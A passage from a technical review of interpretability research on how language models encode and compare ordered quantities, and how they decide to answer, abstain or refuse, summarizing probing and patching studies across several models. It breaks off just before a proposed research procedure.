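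Models can share a number geometry without sharing a mechanism for comparing numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in transformers, recurrent networks and classical word embeddings. A word embedding is only a table with one vector per word, so it has no heads or neurons that could compare anything. Even among models with these patterns, only some arrange the numbers so that a linear classifier can read off the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

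### Similar curves in other tasks and models

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the row and column numbers of large tables lie on curves much like the one for the character count, with the same ringing. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points that attract their neighbors and repel the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, a shape other researchers had already found for colors, dates and years. The simulation suggests that a model may form such a curve when it packs many ordered values into a few dimensions, regardless of how it later uses the curve.

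T-Tech looked for the character-count curve in several open models, using the layer where a linear probe read the count best:

| Model | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Steps turning the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 57.7% |

In these models the count is clearest somewhat later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three components capture nearly all of it in every model except GPT-2, compared with six in Haiku. Size doesn't explain which models learn to count. Pythia 410M predicted 63.8% of the line breaks correctly, but the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more.

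The steady turning in the last column is weaker evidence for a circle than it looks. Suppose the first two principal components of the count $c$ are

$$\left(\cos\frac{\pi c}{150},\ \cos\frac{2\pi c}{150}\right)$$

As $c$ goes from 0 to 150, these points trace a parabola, yet their angle around the origin always turns the same way, by an average of 1.8 degrees per character (1.76 to 1.94 across the four models). Principal component analysis tends to produce waves like these from any sequence that changes smoothly. The turning therefore shows that the counts are in order, but not that they lie on a circle that a head could rotate.

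Todd and colleagues provide causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. When they deleted the three main components of the count at layer 5, the model's line-breaking errors rose sharply, whereas deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. Like the deletions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this deletion can't show that the model needs the curve itself. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation across individual tokens, so the real code is much noisier than a plot of averages suggests.

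### A line learned from neighboring pairs

Ordered items can also end up on a nearly straight line. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items. Training included only neighboring pairs, such as A before B and B before C, but the models also learned to order distant pairs. With 15 items, the first principal component of the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden rank.

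Singh explains this using weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Suppose the model reads a score $s_i$ for each item along one direction, and neighboring scores must differ by at least $\gamma$. Anything an embedding contains outside that direction makes it longer without helping the comparison, so the penalty removes it. The remaining problem is

$$\min \sum_i s_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}-s_i \ge \gamma$$

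For five items with $\gamma = 1$, the solution is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. Items three places apart then differ by 3, although the model never saw them together. This also explains why the trained models were more confident about distant pairs. The derivation gives equal gaps, but the real embeddings spread out at the ends. The line also deteriorated with further training, and Singh reports results from the point where accuracy on distant pairs was highest.

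Singh examined how the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B represents the digits 0–9, the months and size words such as "tiny" and "enormous". In each set, position along one of the main components correlated with rank, at about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. The directions that best predicted rank in the three sets were nearly at right angles in every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order.

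That conclusion needs more data. With ten digits or twelve months in a space of over a thousand dimensions, many different directions fit the ranks about equally well, so two fitted directions could be far apart even if the model had a common one. Singh also gave the model each word on its own, with nothing to compare, and didn't intervene on the directions.

Separate storage wouldn't rule out shared computation. Todd and colleagues build on evidence that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" with the same base-10 features it uses to add ordinary numbers. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines small transformers that track several independent variables in orthogonal subspaces. Some heads contributed to several variables, while others served only one.

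### Measuring how heads rearrange a curve

Bassi and Tomar tested whether the twisting in Claude 3.5 Haiku occurs in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks were the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a cell in a table, and the size of a number in ordinary text, measured by its power of ten. For each value $v$, they averaged the residual-stream vectors and multiplied the average $\bar h_v$ by a head's query matrix:

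$$\bar q_v = W_Q\,\bar h_v$$

They then gave each head three scores:

- The twist score is $1 - \text{corr}(d_{\text{resid}}, d_Q)$. Here $d_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distances between all pairs of averages before the multiplication, and $d_Q$ lists them afterward. It is 0 if the distances keep their proportions.
- The alignment score is the share of the variance in the $\bar q_v$ that lies along their first principal component. It is 1 if they form a straight line.
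- The ordinality score is the rank correlation, ignoring its sign, between $v$ and the position of $\bar q_v$ along that component. It is 1 if the values are in perfect order.

The table shows the main results. The probe scores are accuracies on held-out data, except for the R² in the last row.

| Quantity | Probe | Components for 90% of variance | Highest twist, Gemma 2 2B / 9B | Highest twist, Qwen3-4B |
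|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% | 1 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 98–99.6% | 1 | – | – |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.72 |

Bracket depth and table columns thus have nearly one-dimensional codes, but numeric magnitude does not. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 features that varied most with numeric magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. Qwen3-4B had strong twisting for both indentation and numeric magnitude, but the twisting heads had ordinality scores of at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for magnitude. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads usefully rearrange an ordered code, whereas the magnitude heads only scramble one.

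The bracket result is weaker than its single dominant component makes it seem. In Gemma 2 2B, depth 0 has its own direction, and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier and a tight cluster always give one dominant component, even if the cluster has no order. The probe's accuracy also fell from at least 99% on training data to 53–57% on held-out data, which indicates heavy overfitting, though guessing would give only 9%. Bassi and Tomar suggest that bracket depth has a simple code because the model can get it from the token itself. But the same bracket can occur at any depth, so the model generally needs information about earlier brackets.

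The scores also don't quite measure what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplified picture with circles, a boundary head rotates the counts, which leaves every distance between them unchanged, so its twist score would be 0. The score can be high when a head merely drops some of the dimensions that separate the values. Ordinality can also be low when the values are in perfect order. If they lie along an arch, their position along one component can rise and then fall, giving a rank correlation near 0.

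Finally, Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether the models use these codes in their output. They replaced the top three components for one value with those for another and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. For indentation in Qwen3-4B, it fell from 90% to 38%, while replacing random directions barely changed it. This shows that those components hold most of what the probe reads, but the model might not use them.

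### A countdown that works across tasks

The best evidence that the Haiku mechanism recurs comes from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) begins with instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'," which require the model to compare its position in the sentence with the target length. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so they knew what to look for.

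When researchers copied activations for a shorter target into the token "-word", the model became much more likely to write the final word early. The copying had this effect only up to layer 18, which suggested that heads in that layer read the target. Only three heads in the layer had a sizable output from that token. One responds fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the very end. Their ranges overlap, like those of the boundary heads, and their combined output is largest just before the target.

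The model can also infer an unstated target length. If a text contains two random strings of 40 characters, the model predicts that a third will have about the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the model stores this length at the mark that closes each string. When they replaced the activations at those marks with ones from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually ended the third string near the new length.

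The researchers then compared the heads' queries with their keys, which Bassi and Tomar had not done. The keys for different lengths form a curve, and so do the queries for different positions. For two of the heads, a query is most similar to the key whose length equals the current position. The third head pairs earlier positions with longer lengths. The similarities also show ringing. This is strong evidence that the same transformation occurs in a model from another developer, although most of the alignment is near equality rather than at a clear offset.

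To find other uses of these heads, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from layer 18's attention output near the end of a sentence and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. The examples are impressively varied, but the researchers picked them by hand from the strongest responses. They also didn't test whether disabling the three heads made the model lose track of these lengths. The model therefore probably reuses these heads, but the causal evidence is mainly for the stored length.

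### When tasks share components

Other studies found less sharing. In Bassi and Tomar's experiments, any two tasks shared between zero and eight of their 20 strongest twister heads, and no head made the top 20 for all four tasks in any model. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, two random sets of 20 would share about two. Eight is clearly more than chance, but we would expect four random sets to have no head common to all of them.

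In GPT-2 small, the two heads that *Beyond Patching* links to the greater-than task had no clear effect on ten other tasks. Most of those tasks don't involve comparing quantities, so the heads could still be useful for other comparisons.

Overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that two tasks share a geometry. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for tasks as different as addition, copying colors and multiple-choice science questions. The vast majority of the shared components were MLPs. Two comparison tasks that both depend on the MLP in layer 10 may therefore use different neurons within it. The amount of overlap also depended on the method used to find the circuits.

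Xu found that different models often don't rely on the same kind of attention head for the same task. Xu tested greater-than and three other tasks, including one in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy on that task by 82 percentage points, but raised OLMo 1B's by 6 and OLMoE 1B-7B's by 26. Across the four tasks and three models, no two task-model pairs depended mainly on the same kind of head to a similar degree. Xu disabled only a few heads at a time, so redundant heads could explain some of the small effects.

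### The comparisons side by side

The table summarizes the mechanisms covered so far. "Strong" means that interventions changed the output as predicted over many inputs, and the rating applies only to the part named.

| Task and model | Code | Where the quantities meet | Comparison step | Output | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Ordered years, exact code unknown | Logits of all endings | Neurons with different cutoffs | Later years more likely | Strong for components, none for geometry |
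| Room on the line, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two curves | Attention score | Alignment at an offset | Characters remaining | Strong for the count, indirect for the alignment |
| Whether a word fits, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two nearly straight codes | Sum at one token | Flat boundary | Line break or word | Weak for the boundary |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Two curves | Attention score | Alignment near equality | Distance from the end | Strong for the stored length, indirect for the heads |
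| Larger number, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One direction per number | Sum at the second number | Local, then global comparator neurons | Position of the larger number | Strong that the plane is sufficient |
| Earlier birth, Llama 3 8B | Small subspace | Unknown | Unknown | Yes or no | Moderate for the code |
| Mixed units, Qwen3-4B-Base | Number and unit differences | Second unit | Probably a sum of cues | Chosen quantity | Moderate for the differences |
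| Color and fruit, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sparse features | Attention score | Match or clash | Yes or no | Good, but on few prompts |
| Stated sum, four small models | Digits | Attention score | Match between digits | Valid or invalid | Moderate for the heads |
| Result and target, Qwen2.5-3B | Unknown | Attention or later neurons | Unknown | "This works" | Strong for the heads |

In this table, attention scores mostly test whether two values are close or match, while tests of which value is larger mostly happen after attention, often in MLP neurons. This makes sense because a dot product can easily produce a peak where two values match, and a neuron can easily produce a step where one value exceeds the other. An exception is the small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, which does so with its attention scores.

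### Why Haiku uses curves and Qwen a line

Gurnee and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues disagree less about whether models compute with curves than their titles suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses nearly straight codes and a flat boundary to decide whether the next word fits. The difference is in the earlier step, in its boundary heads. Hindupur and colleagues also limit their claim to comparison and allow that tasks such as addition may use more of the curve.

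The difference most likely comes from what each task requires. Naming the larger number requires only the sign of the margin, so any direction that keeps the numbers in order is enough. To break a line, Haiku needs the actual distance to the end, which its boundary heads provide. The countdown in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct supports this explanation, since it also requires a distance and uses curves.

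Range and precision may matter too. The character count runs from 1 to 150, and an error of one character can put a break in the wrong place. Hindupur and colleagues' main experiments used two-digit numbers that were at least 10 apart, for which a rough reading along one direction is enough. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also compares closer pairs correctly, but nobody has checked whether it uses the same direction for them. Bassi and Tomar's results on numeric magnitude don't show whether it does, because all two-digit numbers have the same power of ten.

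Nobody has traced both tasks in either model, so the models may also differ. The methods also differed. Hindupur and colleagues often used a search that returns directions, while Gurnee and colleagues patched a whole six-dimensional subspace. Each method could make its own kind of code look more important.

One way to settle this would be to study both tasks in the same open model. Qwen3-8B is a reasonable candidate, because it has an ordered character-count code and predicts 62.5% of line breaks correctly. Researchers could split each code into its best-fitting straight line and whatever is left over:

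$$\gamma(q) = a + q\,u + \rho(q)$$

They could then patch $q\,u$ and $\rho(q)$ separately. If the task explains the difference, patching $q\,u$ alone should change which number the model picks, but changing where it breaks a line should also require patching $\rho(q)$. If patching $q\,u$ alone changed both, the difference would more likely come from the models or the methods.

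## Decisions to answer, abstain or refuse

When Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a word fits on a line, the two quantities it compares have units, and researchers can vary each of them. It is less clear which quantities determine whether a model answers a question, says it doesn't know, or refuses a request. The model might compare two varying quantities, test one against a fixed threshold, or simply give the reply with the highest logit. For several of these decisions, researchers don't yet know which of the three happens.

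*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the reasons for abstaining into ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values. For ambiguous questions, it cites an experiment in which very few neurons carried most of the signal, and changing them led the model to ask for clarification instead of answering. The experiment shows that one quantity affects the reply, but it doesn't identify a second quantity that the model compares it with, so it is unknown whether the model handles ambiguous questions by comparing two quantities.

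### Declining by default

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a sports figure with that name. When the model instead continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it makes up the answer "pickleball".

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format switch them on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

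A simple version of this circuit is

$$\text{can't answer} = \text{ReLU}(b - k)$$

where $b$ is the default push toward declining and $k$ is the strength of the known-answer features. Suppose $b$ is 5. If $k$ is 8 for Jordan and 0 for Batkin, the result is 0 for Jordan and 5 for Batkin. Only $k$ varies here, because the chat format supplies about the same $b$ every time. The best verdict is therefore one quantity against a fixed threshold, followed by a competition between outputs, since other features push the model to name a sport.

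Interventions support this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those features on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Underspecified". However, the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. The circuit therefore probably explains only part of the decision.

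### How a familiar name leads to a made-up answer

A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to the question. When a user asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku names a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-answer features are active, though less than for Jordan, and they inhibit the "can't answer" features. When researchers substantially weakened the known-answer features, the model declined to answer.

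In the simple version, $k = 6$ gives $\text{ReLU}(5-6) = 0$, the same result as for Jordan, although the model can't recall a paper. The threshold works correctly, but $k$ measures familiarity with the person instead of knowledge of the paper. Raising $b$ to 7 would prevent this mistake, but the model would also decline any question with a $k$ of 6 that it could have answered.

Gemma 2 2B also has features for known and unknown entities. Researchers found them with a sparse dictionary trained on the base model, but changing them also affected whether the chat model declined to answer. Chat training may therefore have given an existing signal a new use. The same changes disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the final token, so the signal may also influence which facts reach the answer.

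*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated a published intervention of this kind on 400 questions. The intervention added the direction for unknown entities at the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316, as 197 answers became abstentions and 13 abstentions became answers. The increase was similar for all four types of entity, ranging from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for movies.

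Replies that denied the entity's existence or rejected the question's premise rose from 43 to 105, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Adding the direction therefore does more than make the model admit ignorance. The experiment shows that a strong push along this direction can control abstention, but it does not show that the feature has this effect at its normal strength.

### Answering and abstaining as competing outputs

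*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures the competition between answering and abstaining by dividing the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the rest. The margin $\Delta$ compares the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

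Here $v_k$ is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, and $\kappa$ collects the remaining terms. If the heads contribute 3 in total, the MLPs contribute −4 and the other terms add 0.5, the margin is −0.5 and the model leans toward abstaining. The paper defines the circuit as the heads and MLPs that causally influence this margin.

This helps locate components that matter. But the margin, like any competition between logits, isn't evidence of an earlier comparison, so by itself it supports only the conclusion that the outputs compete. To support a stronger conclusion, researchers need to find a quantity that drives the margin.

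### Does confidence drive abstention?

Confidence is the most obvious candidate for a quantity that models use to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often answers with that probability were correct. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

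GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose. With the option to abstain, it did so 56.6% of the time, and 69.1% of its remaining answers were correct. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of related text on Wikipedia. Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted curve is roughly

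$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(C-77)/20}}$$

where $C$ is confidence in percent. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain at 77%. This is a soft cutoff, because the curve still gives a 27% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 97%, and a 27% chance of answering at 57%.

GPT-4o behaves as if it compares one quantity, its confidence, with a fixed threshold, but this is only a description of its behavior. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit, so much of the variation remains unexplained. The 77% threshold is also specific to one prompt, which advised the model to play it safe and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did have one.

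Kumaran and colleagues tested causation in Gemma 3 27B. They separately averaged its activations on 25 questions where the best option was far more probable than abstaining and on 25 where the gap was small. They then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream on other questions, or subtracted it. Without this intervention, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it rose to 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

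Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how confidence translates into abstention. They measured the shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Because Gemma 3 27B always chose the most probable option, this measure is almost the same as the decision, which makes the 67% less informative than it seems.

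The direction was built from the gap between answering and abstaining. The experiment therefore shows that activations in the middle layers control the competition between the two outputs. It is weaker evidence that the model compares a separate confidence signal with a threshold.

### When instructions move the cutoff

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated cutoff, which varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The models abstained more as the cutoff rose, and their confidence from the first round still predicted which questions they skipped. In GPT-4o, confidence and the cutoff had effects of similar size on abstention.

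The model didn't follow the instruction exactly. Again leaving out the adjustment for difficulty, the cutoff at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was about

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

With a confidence of 80%, this gives a cutoff $T_{50}$ of 46%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a cutoff of 80%, so GPT-4o was more cautious than the prompt asked.

By the equal-shift criterion, raising both confidence and the cutoff by 10 points should leave the margin unchanged. But for GPT-4o, the margin $1.80\,C - T - 97.6$ rises by 8 points. The other models differ:

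| Model | Weight on confidence | Change in margin when both rise by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | −3.4 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 comes close to passing. However, the researchers rescaled confidence, and the models may encode it in different units, so the network could still be making a true comparison even if the weight is not 1.

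We also can't tell from the fitted formula where the comparison happens. A high cutoff in the prompt might raise the logit for abstaining, while high confidence separately raises the logit for an answer. Together, these effects would produce the same behavior as a comparison in an earlier layer. The behavior is therefore consistent with a comparison of two varying quantities, but the network may compare them only through its output logits. Kumaran and colleagues describe their account as functional and make no claim about how a transformer implements it.

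The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained for most cutoffs. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain most reliably at a cutoff of 100%.

### A decision that forms before the prompt asks for it

The word "confidence" can be misleading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. A later prompt showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know." Across eight models, including four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC.

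In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on activations at the position just after the answer, before the abstention prompt. At layer 38, a probe for the model's later choice of whether to abstain reached an AUC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness leveled off at about 0.66. At the end of the question, the best AUCs were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. The information about the choice thus appears mostly after the model has answered.

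The activations formed two groups along the direction that best predicted whether the model would abstain. The smaller group made up 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model abstained. This suggests that a nonlinear step had already turned a graded quantity into a nearly binary one. But training a probe to separate two outcomes selects for directions along which they form two groups, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

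Kumaran also found a direction associated with high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with a direction for high output probability. Pushing the activations toward low confidence along the remaining direction made Gemma 4 31B abstain more often. Pushing them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. At least two partly separate signals seem able to influence whether the model abstains.

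The decision isn't final at this point, though. Four models tested without reasoning generally abstained less often when Kumaran left a cautionary clause out of the later prompt. The activations after the answer come before that prompt and can't depend on it, so the prompt's wording must also affect the decision. It isn't known whether the wording moves a cutoff that the model applies to a stored signal or just makes one output more likely.

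### Harm and refusal

A model could refuse based on how harmful a request seems alone, or it could weigh the harm against something else, such as the value of helping. Claude 3.5 Haiku has at least partly separate representations of harm and refusal. Features for particular dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features, which activate features that promote a refusal. The "harmful request" features are often active at the line break after the user's message, so information about harm is available before the model writes its first word.

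Features for particular dangers and features for refusal probably also have different origins. Many of the danger features respond to ordinary pretraining text, but dictionaries trained only on such text contained very few refusal features. Chat training seems to have connected many existing concepts of harm to a more general response.

Some requests are harmful only because of what they combine. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using both together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. A fixed threshold would be enough to detect the combination. If each substance adds 1 to a neuron's input and the neuron switches on above 1.5, it responds only when both are present. But nobody has shown that the model uses such a neuron.

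*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that refusal lies along a direction, and that particular neurons or subspaces play a large part in it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, dozens of features, in several loose groups, contributed consistently to refusals of 200 harmful prompts. This pattern looks more complicated than a single score with one cutoff. It also doesn't show what the model compares harm with, so we don't know whether refusal depends on comparing two quantities.

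### Harm in an attention score

Preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) show more directly how signs of harm can affect a choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. The base model, without chat training, still answered every question correctly.

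Claude 3.5 Haiku's "correct answer" features, which Kamath and colleagues had studied, were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the heads that normally copy the right letter no longer attended to it reliably. At these heads, a refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with features for harmful phrases on the key side, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

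Suppose, for example, that the right option normally has an attention score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 1, so the head attends to the right option about 20 times as much. If signs of harm subtract 4 from the right option's score and 1 from the wrong one's, both scores become 0 and the head attends to the two options equally. Subtracting the same amount from both would leave their relative attention unchanged, so the harm-related signal must be stronger on the right option, perhaps because that option contains the harmful information.

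The two signals roughly canceling out would also explain the accuracy of 48.1%. A model that consistently picked the wrong option would score close to 0. Anthropic found that changing the refusal feature changed the model's choices, so the feature has a causal role.

Of these refusal results, this one comes closest to a comparison of two varying quantities, because evidence for an answer and evidence of harm enter the same score with opposite signs. But the researchers didn't vary the two by degrees to test whether stronger evidence for the right answer could offset stronger evidence of harm. The heads may instead add up separate influences before the softmax selects between the options. The verdict for this task is also unknown. Features for medical symptoms and for requests to help with fraud interact with the refusal feature in a similar way, so the mechanism may extend beyond multiple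 choice.

### Reporting a change in activations

Models sometimes have to decide whether to report something about their own activations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three open models a list of ten labeled words. In some runs, they added the direction for an unrelated concept to the activation at one of the words, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". In the runs with a change, Qwen3-4B was right 54% of the time on average, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words.

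These figures come from favorable cases, because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. Replacing the concept with a random direction of the same size produced about as many reports as making no change. The reports therefore depend on more than the size of the change.

The researchers identified what they call gate heads, which affect whether the model reports a change. They trained a selection method to find two sets of 32 heads in the middle layers, one whose outputs would most strongly promote a report and one whose outputs would most strongly suppress it. The sets overlap by about half. The table shows the effect of swapping only these heads' outputs at the final token between runs with and without a change.

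| Model | "None" despite a change: before → after swap | Report without a change: before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, mostly determine which word the model names. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38–40% of cases and the word from the gate heads' run in 3–5%. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, router outputs alone could not fully restore a report, and the models still answered "none" 54–76% of the time.

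This case counts as competition between outputs, because the selection method chose gate heads by how much they shifted the logits of the ten labels relative to "none". It is unknown whether the heads also compare the changed activation with a normal one or test it against a fixed threshold. The researchers used only one strength of change per model, so they couldn't see how strong the change must be before reports begin.

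### Adding up evidence

A model may also have to accumulate evidence before it answers. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven open models one letter per conversation turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. With 22 As and 18 Bs, for example, the answer is A. A model could solve this by adding 1 to a running total for every A, subtracting 1 for every B, and checking the sign at the end.

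The researchers estimated how much each position influenced the answer by fitting

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $y$ is the model's final preference for A over B, $b$ is a constant, and $x_i$ is 1 for an A, −1 for a B and 0 for any other letter. An accurate count requires equal weights $w_i$. With the letters A, A, A, B, B, equal weights of 1 give a total of 1, so the answer is A. But weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 give −0.9, and the answer wrongly becomes B.

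When the models answered immediately, their weights were much like these. The first letter had a little influence, the middle letters had very little, and the last letters had the most. On average, the probability they assigned to the right answer was about the same as chance. When the models reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal and the answers improved. In examples the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and then attended to those counts when answering.

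The study doesn't show a stopping threshold, an amount of evidence at which a model stops collecting more and answers. In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues fixed the model's response to "WAIT" at every turn before the last, so it couldn't stop early. In a second experiment, models could answer at any point, but the analysis covers only how they weighted the letters and how accurate and confident their answers were, not how much evidence made them stop. Over ten games with feedback, the models became more confident while assigning less probability to the right answer.

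Reasoning length also provides little evidence of such a threshold. A model that stopped counting once one letter was far enough ahead would finish much sooner when the difference was large. Reasoning did get shorter as the relative difference grew, but its length depended much more on the number of letters. The models seem mostly to have recounted the whole sequence.

When the models answer after reasoning, they probably compare two varying quantities, since they write down both counts. The evidence is a handful of selected examples, and Xue and colleagues didn't change the written counts to see whether the answer changed too. When the models answer immediately, it is unknown whether they make this comparison. They might keep a running difference but fail to use it, and the researchers didn't probe for one. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running character count for line breaking, so a transformer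 can learn to keep a running count without writing it down.

### Signs of alignment or addition

None of these studies directly shows that decisions to answer, abstain, refuse or report involve the alignment or addition geometry found in line breaking or number comparison.

In the multiple-choice task, evidence for an answer and signs of harm interact in an attention score, as the character count and line width do. But Anthropic measured interactions between individual features rather than ordered sets of values, so there are no curves to align.

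The gate heads involve alignment in a looser sense, because it matters how well a head's query lines up with the change in the keys. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 1.08–1.22 times as much as concepts they located poorly, but the heads' queries picked up 1.20–1.80 times as much of the main change. This is still one signal that a head reads more or less strongly, and the researchers didn't identify a second quantity that it might be compared with.

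In Gemma 4 31B, the directions for correctness and for the later choice are almost at right angles (cosine −0.01), and the cases separate along the choice direction alone. In a comparison by addition, the boundary would depend on both coordinates. Nearly perpendicular directions would suit addition, but the choice direction already represents the outcome.

Most of these experiments also contrast extremes, such as a famous name with an unknown one, or an altered activation with a normal one. Gurnee and colleagues could see the curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had activations for 150 character counts. Confidence has a comparable scale, unlike familiarity and harm. Kumaran and colleagues had graded confidence, eleven stated cutoffs and access to the activations in Gemma 3 27B. But they analyzed the activations only for prompts without a stated cutoff, so their results don't show how the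 model represents the cutoff or where it compares the cutoff with confidence.

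## How to search a model for an unknown comparison

Researchers who study number comparison know from the start which two quantities the model compares. Researchers who study a decision such as whether to refuse a request may not know what the quantities are, or even whether there are two. Line breaking is a useful precedent because Gurnee and colleagues started with the wrong quantities.

### How the line-breaking mechanism came to light

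Probing and patching alone failed for Gurnee and colleagues. At the time, they hadn't separated the character count from the line width, and they didn't know that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the width only at line breaks. Their first probes also assumed each quantity lay along a single direction.

Sparse dictionary features and an attribution graph provided better candidates, but the features were confusing at first. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated them didn't reveal how they differed.

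The differences became clear only when the researchers ran the features on text they had wrapped at known widths. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count and found the ten count features, whose overlapping ranges suggested a curve. They studied the curve and how the boundary heads transform it only after finding these features.

Gurnee and colleagues call this an existence proof more than a general recipe. Finding the curves took a lot of their time and was possible only because they could calculate the exact character count at every token. Nobody can label a request's level of harm that exactly.

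### A procedure for other decisions

The same order of work suggests a procedure for a decision whose quantities are unknown:

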